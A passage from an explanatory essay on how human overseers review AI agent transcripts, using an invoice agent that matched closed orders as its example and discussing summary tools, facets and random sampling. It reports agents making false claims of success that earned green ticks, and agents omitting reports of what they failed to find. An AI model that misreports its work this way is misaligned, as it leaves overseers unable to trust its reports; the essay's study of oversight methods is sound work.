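For the final study, the researchers therefore marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and added these marks to the full record of the agent's steps. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. The new display made people faster and more confident but barely more accurate. They were right in 37 of 48 cases with it and 35 of 48 without it. The researchers had made the marks by hand and copied the agent's own claims,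 so a false claim of success received a green tick.

People therefore valued reports of what was missing, but the study doesn't show that such reports made them more accurate. They could still be very useful to Ruth. If every preparing agent had to list what it looked for and did not find, the 12 transcripts might contain the line "no open order for this invoice". She would then have a reason to ask how the agent had filled in the number, even if she had never thought of closed orders. This works only if the agent reports that it found nothing, and an agent that treats an old order as a match will leave the line out.

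### What someone has to decide before the tool runs

Each of these tools replaces the overseer's question with choices made earlier. The staff who run Clio choose its facets, and for the 2024 US elections they first selected conversations about politics. If Ruth's tool groups transcripts by the task the agent performed, the closed orders fall under invoice matching, but they stand out if it groups transcripts by where the agent got each piece of information it entered. Someone could choose the second facet without thinking of closed orders, just by considering in general where an agent's information comes from.

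Instructions about what to omit matter as much. Hodoscope's summary prompt includes an instruction to leave out specific names and the content of successful output, so that similar actions on different projects end up close together. The same instruction would remove the old order number.

Rarity is also a poor guide to importance. If the use of closed orders spread from 12 transcripts to 3,000, its distinctiveness in the example would fall from 4.47 to about 0.6, below that of letters to suppliers, although the harm would have grown. A summary by size would show it, because it would then be the second-largest group. Ruth should therefore look at both ends of the list. She also has to keep reading it every week, even though most of the oddities will be harmless and people who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

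Random reading avoids both the summaries and the designer's categories, because Ruth sees the old order number itself, but she sees very few transcripts. She can combine it with grouping by reading three full transcripts from each of 60 groups, or 180 in all. If the 12 have a group of their own, she is certain to read some of them, whereas 180 transcripts drawn purely at random would include one only about 20% of the time. If the software has put the 12 in a large group, she loses most of that advantage, and it is then worth spending part of her reading time on transcripts that no tool has chosen.
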